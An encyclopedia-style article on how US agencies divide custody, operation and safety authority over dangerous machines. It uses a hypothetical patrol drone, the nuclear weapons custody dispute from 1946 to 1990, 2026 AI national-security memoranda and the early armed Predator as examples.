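# Military and State Custody of Autonomous Machines

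## What custody of a machine means in government

Custody of a machine is the responsibility for holding and guarding it, which need not include the right to use it. Since 1946 American agencies have disputed custody of nuclear weapons, armed drones, tools for breaking into computers and, in 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) models. The disputes have mostly been about which part of the government should hold the machine, which part may use it, and who can order the others to stop.

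Autonomous systems make these disputes harder to settle. An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody sets it off, so an agency that keeps it under lock prevents its use. A lock does much less to stop a drone in the air or a program running on somebody else's computers. Someone has to notice that the machine is going wrong and halt it, and that person may work for a different agency from the one that owns it.

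### Five powers over one machine

Control of a machine consists of five powers that a government can give to different offices, so the question of who controls it can have several correct answers at once. In a hypothetical case, a coastguard buys a patrol drone to look for smugglers. The air force flies it because it has the crews and runways. An intelligence service picks out the boats and gives the order to fire, and because it wrote the targeting software, it also decides who may look at that software. A safety office tests the aircraft and certifies it.

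| Power | What the holder can do | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Keep, store, lend or withhold the machine | Coastguard |
| Access | Inspect the machine, its software and its records, and let others do so | Intelligence service, for the targeting software |
| Operation | Start, steer and switch off the machine | Air force |
| Authority to use | Decide that the machine shall act, and against what | Intelligence service |
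| Power to judge safety and stop | Test the machine, declare it unsafe and order a halt | Safety office |

Suppose the safety office finds that in low evening sun the drone mistakes fishing boats for smugglers' launches. It withdraws the certificate and tells the other agencies to stop flying the drone. The effect depends on what the law requires the certificate for. If every flight requires a valid one, the crews have to land their drones, and a commander who sends them up again breaks the law. If only the purchase required it, the coastguard cannot buy more of these drones but can keep flying the ones it owns. If the office only advises, the air force will weigh its advice against the intelligence service's wish to carry on.

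Even a binding order is hard to enforce. The safety office cannot bring the drone down because it has no radio link to it, and it cannot confirm that flights have stopped unless the air force shows it the logs. The intelligence service may reply that the fault lies in secret software the office has never examined, so the office's diagnosis is worthless. The coastguard owns the drone but cannot simply take it back, because it is in an air force hangar. The dispute then goes to an official who outranks all four agencies, usually the president in the United States, and can take weeks to settle. Until then, the safety office has real power only if the default rule keeps the drone on the ground, and otherwise the operators have it.

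### Where authority comes from

In the United States, an agency's power over a machine can come from a statute, a presidential order, a budget or an agreement with another agency. A president can issue or revoke an order quickly, but enacting or repealing a statute requires Congress. President Truman created the Central Intelligence Group by presidential order in 1946, and Congress turned it into the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) by statute a year later (Chesney, 2012, *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*).

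The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's directive of June 5, 2026 on AI in national security, shows the limits of an order. Its closing provisions leave intact any authority the law already grants to a department and make the whole directive subject to "the availability of appropriations". The memorandum calls for a national-security test range for AI, but the range has to wait until Congress pays for it. Agreements between agencies are weaker still. They can divide work, costs and data, but they cannot give either agency a power that Congress or the president has withheld. The air force in the example probably flies the coastguard's drone under such an agreement, which either agency could let lapse.

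A single directive can also split authority by type of system. The same memorandum requires the head of the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) to end contracts for the department's own sensitive systems with companies that repeatedly act against the president's AI policy. The Director of National Intelligence has the same duty for the intelligence agencies' systems, and other agency heads have it for theirs. Each may grant exceptions of up to a year, so one agency could drop a supplier while another keeps it.

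The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the power to judge and stop it. The memorandum gives that power largely to the users. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals-intelligence and cyber agency, works with the Director of National Intelligence to write the standard methods for testing national-security AI. Two White House officials review the methods before publication. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system on which a mission depends.

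Who issues binding security directives for a machine also depends on the network it runs on. A further memorandum, which Trump signed a week later, re-established a committee, headed by the NSA director, that can issue them for systems that handle classified information (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues them for civilian federal networks. The NSA director also decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability, under an executive order that the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes.

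### Title 10 and Title 50

Almost every argument over who may use such a machine involves two parts of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers a range of security matters, including the standing powers of the CIA. Government lawyers use "Title 10" and "Title 50" as shorthand for military operations and intelligence activities, respectively, which have different approval requirements and different overseers in Congress.

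Covert action, the most sensitive activity under Title 50, is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends to keep its role hidden. The Congressional Research Service (2019), Congress's research staff, takes this definition from the statute. The president must first determine that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. According to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Presidential Approval and Reporting of Covert Actions* (2026), the determination must be in writing or, in an emergency, become a written finding within 48 hours. It cannot approve an action that has already happened. The government then reports the action to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

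"Traditional military activities" fall outside the definition, so these duties do not apply to them. As Chesney described the rules in 2012, a secret military operation needed approval from the president or the defence secretary if it prepared for an open operation still being planned. If it accompanied hostilities already under way, it needed no such approval, even when it took place in another country. Nor did the Pentagon have to report it to the intelligence committees. In 2003 the Senate's intelligence committee tried to extend its oversight to some of these operations, but the Pentagon and the armed services committees of both chambers resisted, and the attempt failed.

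An operation's legal label does not always show who carries it out. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, called the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden a "title 50" operation and said he had overall command. Navy SEALs under a military headquarters, the Joint Special Operations Command, carried it out, and Panetta added that the admiral in charge of that headquarters had actual command. Authority to use and operation lay in different places. Chesney also said in C4ISRNET's *Does NSA support of CYBERCOM blur lines* (2016) that nothing in existing law barred Cyber Command, the military's command for computer operations, from conducting a Title 50 operation if the president designated it as one. The patrol drone could therefore fly a military mission one week and an intelligence mission the next, with different people approving each mission and different committees learning of it.

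Lawyers disagree about how much of this is a real problem. Wall (2011), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, holds that the two titles are "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive", that the defence secretary has powers under both, and that an operation under military command and on the secretary's order is a military operation. This rule works for naming an operation, but it does not answer Chesney's complaint that a lethal, unacknowledged mission may escape presidential approval and notice to Congress because of its name. Chesney proposed that outside combat zones the level of approval should follow the risk of the operation, whichever agency runs it. Congress has since settled one part of the dispute in the military's favour. Section 394(c) of Title 10 counts secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, and *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*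 (2024) cites it alongside the older fights between agencies.

### What classification does to a safety review

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret. *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Obama signed, sets the rules for most subjects. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a statute makes secret from the moment it exists. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they have authorised in writing may classify information for the first time. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose leak could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. Anyone who later copies or summarises the material must carry over the marking.

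The subjects that officials may classify include weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". A machine's faults, which a safety reviewer needs to see, can therefore be secret in their own right.

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. Whoever holds the information decides whether someone has a need to know, according to a government pamphlet republished by The Black Vault. Six senior officials, including the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, may restrict access further by setting up a "special access program", a compartment for information under exceptional threat that is open to a reasonably small number of people. An agency can also mark its documents to prohibit anyone from passing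 them to another agency without its consent.

An outside specialist in image recognition might be able to explain in an afternoon why low sun confuses the patrol drone, but she meets none of the three conditions for access. Even if she had a clearance, the intelligence service could still decide that she has no need to know, or that the software belongs to a compartment she has not been admitted to. It could refuse the safety office's own staff for the same reasons.

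In an emergency, an agency head may disclose secrets to people without clearance to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but must share as little as possible with as few people as possible. The agency that holds the secret decides whether to disclose it, and an outsider who does not know about the fault cannot ask it to. The White House's June directive also orders a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national-security problems as needed, but does not set out how they would get clearances.

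Congress has few staff with security clearances. Each member of the House may have at most two cleared personal staff, who may not have access to the most restricted intelligence compartments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The limit for senators is also two, or three if they sit on certain committees. Committees clear their own staff separately, so most of the expert scrutiny has to come from committee staff.

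A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that careless declassification could expose cyber exploits, put foreign relationships at risk and get people killed. A cyber exploit uses a flaw to break into a system, so it stops working once the target learns of the flaw and repairs it. Smugglers would likewise adapt if the safety office published its findings about evening sun, by sailing in the evening.

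Secrecy also spreads well beyond such cases. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), describes documents that the State Department was ready to release until the CIA overruled it, and blames the lack of objective standards across agencies. The last government-wide count, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million decisions that carried an existing marking forward. The oversight office has published no such totals since, because the agencies' data were poor. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. It also encourages challenges to improper markings, but only authorised holders of the information can bring them, which excludes uncleared experts and usually the public.

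### Why agencies compete, and when overlap helps

Writers on bureaucracy commonly cite budgets as one reason agencies fight over the same machine. On this view, an official gains rank, staff and influence as the agency's budget grows, and so has a reason to claim any programme that brings money. American officials call a protected programme a "rice bowl". The theory is probably not enough on its own. *Understanding parallel structures in public administration* (2014), a study of duplicate administration in Switzerland, combines it with the limits on what officials can know and with political dominance.

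The other reason is that agencies have different missions. In 2010 the CIA and the military disagreed over who should carry out attacks on computer networks. The CIA considered some of these attacks covert action, which was traditionally its responsibility, while the military considered them part of its mission against terrorism, according to press reports that Chesney cites. More money would not have settled the dispute. Different missions also lead agencies to judge the same fault differently. A safety office considers the fishermen the drone might kill, while an intelligence service considers the smugglers who get away while the drone is grounded.

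Overlap can still be useful. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, an article that writers on project management still cite, as in *Redundancy is good say what*. Suppose each of two offices misses one dangerous fault in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If either can ground the drone alone, only one fault in a hundred gets past both (0.1 × 0.1). If both must agree to ground it, 19 faults in a hundred get through, because a miss by either office is enough (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A second office therefore makes the drone safer or more dangerous depending on whether each can ground it without the other's consent. Letting either office ground the drone also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly grounds a safe drone one time in ten, the pair will do so 19 times in a hundred.

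The case for overlapping review is weak where it assumes that the offices' errors are independent. Two offices that rely on the same contractor's test data will make the same mistakes, and secrecy may prevent the second office from testing at all. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier work took agencies' behaviour as given and so left out competition and collective-action problems. An office that expects another to catch a fault may look less carefully itself. The case for overlap seems strongest where each reviewer has its own data and access, and can act without the other's consent.

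### The European Union's military exclusion

Whether the EU's AI Act covers a system depends on the system's purpose. The Act imposes duties on AI systems, with stricter ones for those it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems "where and in so far" their marketing or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity.

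If the patrol drone belonged to a member state and served only to find and fire on military targets, the Act would not cover its image-recognition software. If the coastguard used the same software to search for missing swimmers, the Act would apply to that use. The exclusion reflects the limits of the Union's powers more than any judgement about risk, since the software is no safer in military use, where it helps to kill people. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy. A member state can still impose safety rules on its own armed forces, but the Act does not require it to.

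The difficult cases lie between defence and policing. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The contributor also argues that the Act's national security exclusion is hard to reconcile with the case law of the EU's courts, and that a future ruling could use that case law to change the Act's scope. A camera system used to look for terrorists in a railway station, for example, might count as national security or public security. The police and the security service could each describe the same cameras in the terms that suit them, and the description would determine whether the Act's safety duties apply.

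## Nuclear weapons: civilian or military custody, 1946–1990

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the American atomic bomb from the army, which had built it, to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The armed forces regained custody over the next 21 years. The dispute is unusually well documented, partly because the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote its own account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) point out in their online guide to the document, which has the same title, that censors removed many of its numbers and the names of many host countries, though a later release restored some of the custody figures.

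### Why Congress chose civilians

During the war the army's Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, ran the whole atomic programme. The first proposal for peacetime, the May-Johnson bill, would have let serving officers sit on the new agency's board and manage its daily work. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill because it restricted research and because they thought other countries would accept international control of atomic energy only if civilians ran the American programme, as William Lanouette recounts in Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. Groves inadvertently helped them by refusing to give Congress classified information about the bomb. Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge.

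The Act still gave the armed forces a large part in the programme. A Military Liaison Committee connected the AEC with the services, and an officer had to head the AEC's weapons division. The president could also direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time". Continued civilian custody therefore depended on the president, and both the AEC and the armed forces took their case to the White House.

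The same Act made nuclear weapons information, which it calls Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists. On the government's reading, this includes even what a private citizen works out at home. The information stays secret until the government releases it, and in the 1940s the AEC made that decision. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, notes that even the bomb's casing counted as Restricted Data. Military crews could not practise with a casing, or even look at one, without a "Q clearance", which required a full FBI investigation. The AEC therefore controlled who could learn to handle the bomb as well as who held it.

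Congress loosened the rule in 1954 by letting the AEC and the Pentagon jointly move information about the military use of weapons into another category, Formerly Restricted Data. The Pentagon could protect this information under its own procedures. Despite the name, information in this category stays classified. Many pages of the Pentagon's custody history carry the marking.

### The arguments of 1948

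In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman how many atomic bombs the country had. There were about 13, all unassembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them. The figure shocked Truman, according to the Pentagon's atomic energy office. It was so secret that the written report left the number blank.

The services still wanted custody, and in May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined the custody it was requesting, which did not include authority to use the weapons. The custodian would account for the weapons and their parts, guard and inspect them, repair them where it could, and make them available for training and scientific study.

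General Kenneth Nichols put the services' case at a meeting in New Mexico that month and in a memorandum afterwards. He argued for unity of command, with one chain of authority running from the president to the units that would fight. If two authorities controlled the same function, he argued, confusion could leave an essential task undone even if nobody was negligent. He also argued that war planners had to know exactly where the weapons were and what condition they were in, and that the men who would use the bomb in battle could not rely on it unless they had handled, assembled and repaired it.

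Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection and testing. Skilled inspectors also noticed ways to improve the design, which Bradbury believed the military could not learn to do. He wanted civilians to keep the bombs and to agree with the services on a fast procedure for handing them over in an emergency. Donald Carpenter, the arms company executive who chaired the liaison committee, saw a compromise in which the military would take custody and give the AEC access for the inspections that led to better designs.

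Lilienthal refused because he saw civilian control of the bomb as a matter of national principle, not only a technical question. Wellerstein reads Lilienthal's journals as also showing that he feared the military was too eager to use the weapon and was convinced that an agency's first years determine its later powers. Carpenter's compromise would have met Bradbury's objection, but it did not address Lilienthal's concerns.

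The two sides met Truman on July 21, 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein 2025) reconstructs the meeting, largely from Lilienthal's diary. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, asked for the entire stockpile. He argued that split control risked confusion in a surprise attack, that crews needed to know the weapon, that the military could place bombs where they would be needed, and that military experience would improve new designs. Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, then compared the bomb to goods that salesmen take on the road, where they learn customers' complaints. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. He ended the meeting by saying that this was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around."

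Truman told his cabinet two days later that he had refused. He replied formally to Forrestal, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world. Truman saw the Berlin crisis, which had strengthened Forrestal's case for acting quickly, as a reason for caution.

In September Truman tacitly approved NSC-30, a policy paper that reserved the decision to use atomic weapons to the president alone. Until then, the main practical check on their use had been keeping the bombs out of military hands. With the new rule, the military could argue more convincingly that holding the weapons would not take away any of the president's authority.

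The Pentagon kept pressing for custody. In a later Department of Defense statement, *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting defence secretary disagreed with Truman, arguing that atomic weapons "are not basically different from other weapons". He complained that divided responsibility duplicated facilities and required agreement at every level along two parallel lines of authority. The AEC's secrecy had kept soldiers away from bomb casings. He now cited secrecy as a reason to keep civilians out of stockpile planning, arguing that joint planning exposed war plans to people who had no need to know them.

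### How the military acquired the stockpile

The military did most of the work of looking after nuclear weapons before it had custody of them. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had 11 people and the military about 500, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under AEC supervision. The AEC did not have the staff to do this itself. By 1950 some 1,500 trained service personnel were available, so there was much less reason to doubt, as Bradbury had, that the military could maintain the weapons. Lilienthal's argument from principle remained, but the AEC's power now depended on a small staff supervising a much larger military workforce.

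On June 14, 1950, Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 non-nuclear assemblies, which were bombs without their nuclear cores, to the military for training. (Lanouette gives nine, but both the Pentagon's history and Wellerstein give 90.) The Korean War began eleven days later. Truman soon let the military store more non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the cores in the United States. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program* (Anders, Holl and colleagues, 1983), an Energy Department history, describes this as a significant gain in readiness, because in a war only the cores would have to cross the Atlantic.

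The first complete weapons passed into military custody in 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked Truman for a small number of them. Dean telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to agree by the time they met on April 6. The air force took the weapons, nine according to Arms Control Today, to Guam in late June. Dean called the transfer the end of the AEC's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve, though at least one member of the commission already thought AEC custody "an empty concept".

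In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Pentagon would hold the weapons stored overseas and as many at home as readiness required, while the AEC would hold the rest. The rule had little effect at first. When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the AEC held all but a few dozen of the country's approximately 1,000 nuclear weapons, by Wellerstein's count. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives totals of 841 for 1952 and 1,169 for 1953.

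Eisenhower transferred weapons to the military much faster. In June 1953 he gave it enough cores to match the non-nuclear parts it already had at sea and in places under full American control. In December 1954 he approved a plan to disperse weapons to operating bases at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs wanted commanders to have the weapons they would use in the first days of a war close at hand, and spreading out the stockpile would make it harder for an enemy to destroy.

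In August 1955 Eisenhower made an exception for weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC was to keep custody of these even at military bases. It therefore had to send civilian custodians to bomber bases and warships, and a crew could not insert the core of such a bomb without the custodian's approval and presence. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, objected that if a commander evacuated a threatened base, a bomber carrying a bomb without its core would have to land again before it could attack. He also worried that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried.

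The services had some evidence that the system was slow, because a practice alert in June 1955 had shown serious delays in authorising transfers and notifying the custodians. In 1956 the AEC agreed to appoint the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its custodians. These officers were now responsible for keeping the weapons from the crews they commanded. The AEC kept legal custody but no longer had a civilian custodian on site.

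Eisenhower also gave the military more authority to use the weapons. In 1956 he approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon to the military if a senior commander declared a defence emergency, and gave advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. According to Wellerstein, further directives in 1957 allowed field commanders to use them in certain other situations without his explicit approval. In February 1959 he gave the Pentagon custody of all dispersed weapons, whatever their yield, roughly 82 per cent of the stockpile.

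When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, there were some 18,000 nuclear weapons, and the military held about 90 per cent of them. In a paper for the incoming administration, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put its remaining share below 10 per cent and conceded that it had made no concerted effort to invoke civilian control since the spring of 1956. Belk, a White House aide, remarked in his covering note (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*) that the AEC seemed to want to keep custody but had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it".

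The AEC gave up its remaining weapons voluntarily. Under the plan for 1966, it would keep 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the total, at eight Pentagon storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. The stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

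The military gained custody of nuclear weapons through a series of small transfers, each with a plausible military reason. No president ever announced that the military should own the bomb. Chet Holifield, a congressman who followed the matter closely, complained in 1960 of a "gradual step-by-step surrender". To refuse a transfer, a president would have had to reject a specific request from his commanders for the sake of the general principle of civilian custody, which the AEC seldom pressed hard after Lilienthal's chairmanship.

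### Sealed pits and coded locks

Separate custody also depended on how the bomb was built. In early designs, the core was a removable capsule that a crew could insert shortly before use, on some models in flight. The AEC could keep the capsule in a locked room and give the air force the rest of the weapon. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes sealed-pit weapons as having the fissile material built in, inside a shell of high explosive. A civilian agency could not keep the core of such a weapon separately.

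Missiles made civilian custody harder to maintain. Warheads sat on top of rockets in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. The missiles could not have been used for a quick reply if a civilian had to hand over each warhead first. Still, Wellerstein cautions against treating technology as the whole cause. Engineers could have designed weapons to suit civilian custody if it had mattered most to the government.

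From the late 1950s, allied squadrons in Europe each kept two aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, some of them carrying American bombs. This raised a harder legal question because American law required the United States to keep custody of its weapons. Officials took this to mean that nobody could obtain a weapon without authorisation except by force. For weapons that took longer to launch, an American custodian could hold back an arming plug, without which the warhead would not detonate, but an aircraft on alert left less time for such precautions.

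Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy disagreed with the Pentagon, and with each other, about whether the United States kept custody of an American bomb loaded onto an allied aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson held that loading the bomb already made custody joint. Holifield accepted that an American guard beside a parked aircraft might be enough, but "after the wheels are up" he was certain that the United States had lost possession. The State Department and the Pentagon maintained that the United States kept custody under strict controls. Holifield's position seems the most realistic, since a guard on the runway cannot control an aircraft in the air.

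The Kennedy administration chose to put the control inside the weapon. In 1961 a Pentagon official, Marvin Stern, proposed mechanical and electronic interlocks to keep weapons from going off by accident or without authorization, according to a document summary in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. He thought the electronic kind was still years away. The government adopted the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents the weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. In June 1965 President Johnson ordered the locks fitted to nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in continental Europe, for both American and allied forces, beginning with those on quick-reaction alert.

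A coded lock lets one office possess a weapon while another withholds the code needed to fire it. This restored part of the separation that the AEC's custodians had once provided. It also works faster, since a code can be sent by radio instead of flown in like a capsule. But the codes came from the president down the military's own chain of command, so the lock enforced presidential authority without giving the AEC or any other second agency a say. The missiles on American submarines had no such locks during the Cold War, and their crews could physically launch them without a code from outside.

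The political scientist Peter Feaver described the change as one from "custody" to "assurance". His book *Guarding the guardians* treats it as part of a permanent dilemma, in which leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order it and never to work otherwise. Most measures that serve one aim put the other at risk. An additional lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it also makes the weapon useless if the code fails to arrive. A bomber that already carries a complete weapon can leave in minutes, but the weapon is then exposed to any fire on the aircraft. Feaver uses the term "assertive control" for civilians keeping weapons or codes out of military hands, and "delegative control" for civilians relying on officers to obey. The United States moved from assertive towards delegative control in the 1950s, then part of the way back when it introduced the locks.

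A coded lock addresses only one way a weapon can go off without an order. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats safety, security and use control as separate disciplines. The lock belongs to use control, which guards against unauthorized use by people. It does not prevent accidents, such as a fire that sends current through damaged wiring.

### Soviet custody

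The Soviet Union also separated warheads from the forces that would fire them. Western accounts generally hold that the KGB, its security police, at first had custody of the warheads while the armed forces had the aircraft and missiles. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate later took over storage and maintenance. Much less documentation is available than for the American arrangements, and accounts differ on when KGB custody ended and how much of the work the atomic ministry did.

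The KGB and the AEC held weapons for different reasons. The Soviet leadership wanted protection against disloyal officers, and the KGB reported to it through a chain of command separate from the military's. The AEC knew how the bomb worked and could judge whether it was safe. KGB guards could refuse to release a warhead but would not necessarily know if it had a fault. Soviet forces also needed longer to get ready because warheads were stored apart from missiles, and American commanders complained of a similar delay under AEC custody.

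### Sandia's warnings and the SRAM missile

In the late 1950s the AEC worried that the services might accidentally set off a nuclear explosion if they used live weapons in exercises, and it recommended dummies. The Joint Chiefs replied that live weapons were essential to readiness, that their safety features were adequate and that buying large numbers of dummies was unnecessary. The AEC took the matter to Eisenhower. In November 1960, while the AEC still had custody of some weapons, he sided with the Pentagon and gave the AEC only a right to receive reports, according to the paper that Belk forwarded.

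By the end of 1956, responsibility for weapon safety was split between the AEC and the Pentagon. Under an agreement of March 1953, the AEC developed and produced weapons to the Pentagon's specifications. In November 1956, Eisenhower made the Pentagon responsible for the security and safety of the weapons transferred to its bases. In practice, the AEC and its laboratories were responsible for the safety devices inside a weapon, and the Pentagon was responsible for what happened to the weapon at its bases.

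A sealed-pit weapon had its nuclear core built in, so a bomber on alert carried a complete weapon. A crash could detonate the conventional explosive and scatter plutonium. In the worst case, stray current could fire the detonators in the way needed for a nuclear explosion. A 1959 study at Sandia, the AEC laboratory that engineered the weapons' non-nuclear parts, concluded that when weapons were kept at high readiness, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

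Nobody could calculate the percentages without good accident records, and the services kept the records. Their reporting was poor until 1959, after which they reported about 130 mishaps a year. Many were trivial, such as a warhead that fell about four feet off a truck onto the pavement. The official list of nuclear weapon accidents had 13 entries, but a study that Sandia commissioned found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant incidents or accidents between 1950 and March 1968. Sandia had to judge the safety of weapons that the services operated, and it learned late what had happened to them.

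In 1968 the Pentagon required that new weapons have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any one accident, such as a fire or crash. Sandia's engineers met this standard by enclosing the firing circuits in an insulating barrier and letting power in only through a "strong link", a tough switch that closed only on a distinctive signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier they put a "weak link", a part essential to firing that would fail in a fire well before the strong link did, leaving the weapon unable to fire.

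Older weapons lacked this protection, and many were on alert aircraft. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, sent a formal warning to Major General Ernest Graves, who headed the AEC's weapons division. Fowler wrote that designers had expected most of the bombs then in the stockpile to stay in storage bunkers except for brief periods of transport. The services were now keeping them on aircraft, beside fuel and engines. A fire could char plastic insulation until it conducted electricity, or melt solder, giving current a path around a safety switch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* describes the outdated design assumptions in nearly identical terms, which indicates that the laboratory treated the warning as an engineering finding rather than one man's opinion.

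Fowler's letter ensured that senior officials could not later claim ignorance, but Sandia could not order anything. Graves, an army officer serving in the civilian AEC under an arrangement Congress made in 1946, could support a retrofit but did not command the bombers. The Air Force could have taken the weapons off its aircraft at any time, and either the defence secretary or the president could have ordered it to. The AEC was abolished in early 1975, and its weapons work passed to a successor agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy.

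The AEC and the Air Force both had reasons to put off improving old bombs. The AEC and its successors paid for changes to warheads from their own budgets, so this work competed for funds and factory time with the new bombs that the services wanted. The Air Force had to do without each weapon while technicians worked on it. Both could argue that replacements were on the way, and they had little reason to rebuild a bomb they expected to retire in a few years.

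The laboratories did fit better safety devices to some B28 bombs, though even the modified bombs fell short of modern criteria. The Pentagon barred the unmodified B28s from routine alert after it and the Energy Department judged that their behaviour in a plausible accident was unpredictable or undesirable. That restriction is strong evidence that the military could take a risky weapon off alert without waiting for a retrofit.

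It was slower to do so with the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM), a nuclear missile that American bombers had carried since the early 1970s. The chief fear was that a fire could set off the warhead's conventional explosive, or the missile's rocket fuel beside it, and spread plutonium over a wide area. In September 1980 a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, burned for about three hours with nuclear weapons aboard, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered it off the alert bombers after the laboratories' concerns had reached Congress and the newspapers. That December, a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell advised Congress to give safety more weight relative to military requirements.

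Divided responsibility accounts for part of the sixteen-year delay between Fowler's letter and Cheney's order. It slowed the retrofits, because a laboratory had to design them, an energy agency had to pay for them and the Air Force had to release the weapons. It also meant that the engineers most worried about the weapons had no power to ground them. It does not explain why the missile stayed on the aircraft, because Cheney removed it with a single order that required no new design, little money and no consent from outside the Pentagon.

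The rest of the delay owed more to readiness and to doubt about the risk. It was only limited evidence of safety that no American weapon had ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield, though officials who doubted the danger could cite that record. If the chance of such an explosion had been one in a hundred every year, there would still have been about an 85 per cent chance of sixteen years without one (0.99 to the power of 16). But Sandia could not prove that the risk was that high, and the Air Force could say precisely how many weapons it would lose from its alert force. Those weapons mattered less by June 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Cheney was therefore weighing the same hazard against a much smaller loss of readiness, and the timing of his order may owe as much to the end of the Cold War as to the engineers' persistence.

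## The armed Predator: the CIA and the Air Force

The AEC and the armed forces had both wanted custody of the atomic bomb. By contrast, the CIA's director doubted that his agency should fire missiles from the Predator, a small remotely piloted aircraft that the United States armed in 2001. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon wanted to pay for Predators that crashed. Within a few years, though, the CIA was running a long campaign of drone strikes, and its allies in Congress were fighting to keep the military from taking over the campaign.

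### A machine that made no choices

A pilot flew the Predator over a satellite link while a second crew member worked its cameras, so it was not an autonomous system. According to CBS News, it could stay up for more than 40 hours and send back nearly live video. Crews near Afghanistan handled take-off and landing, and operators in the United States took over in between. If the link failed, an autopilot could hold a course or follow a preset route, but it could not pick a target or decide to fire. The Hellfire missile steered itself towards a spot of laser light, which a crew member had to keep on the target.

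The dispute was therefore about who had authority, and rules for approving autonomous weapons would not have settled it. It was also harder to settle with a lock than the nuclear dispute had been, because one agency could own the aircraft, another could house the crew, and a general elsewhere could give the order by telephone, all within a few minutes.

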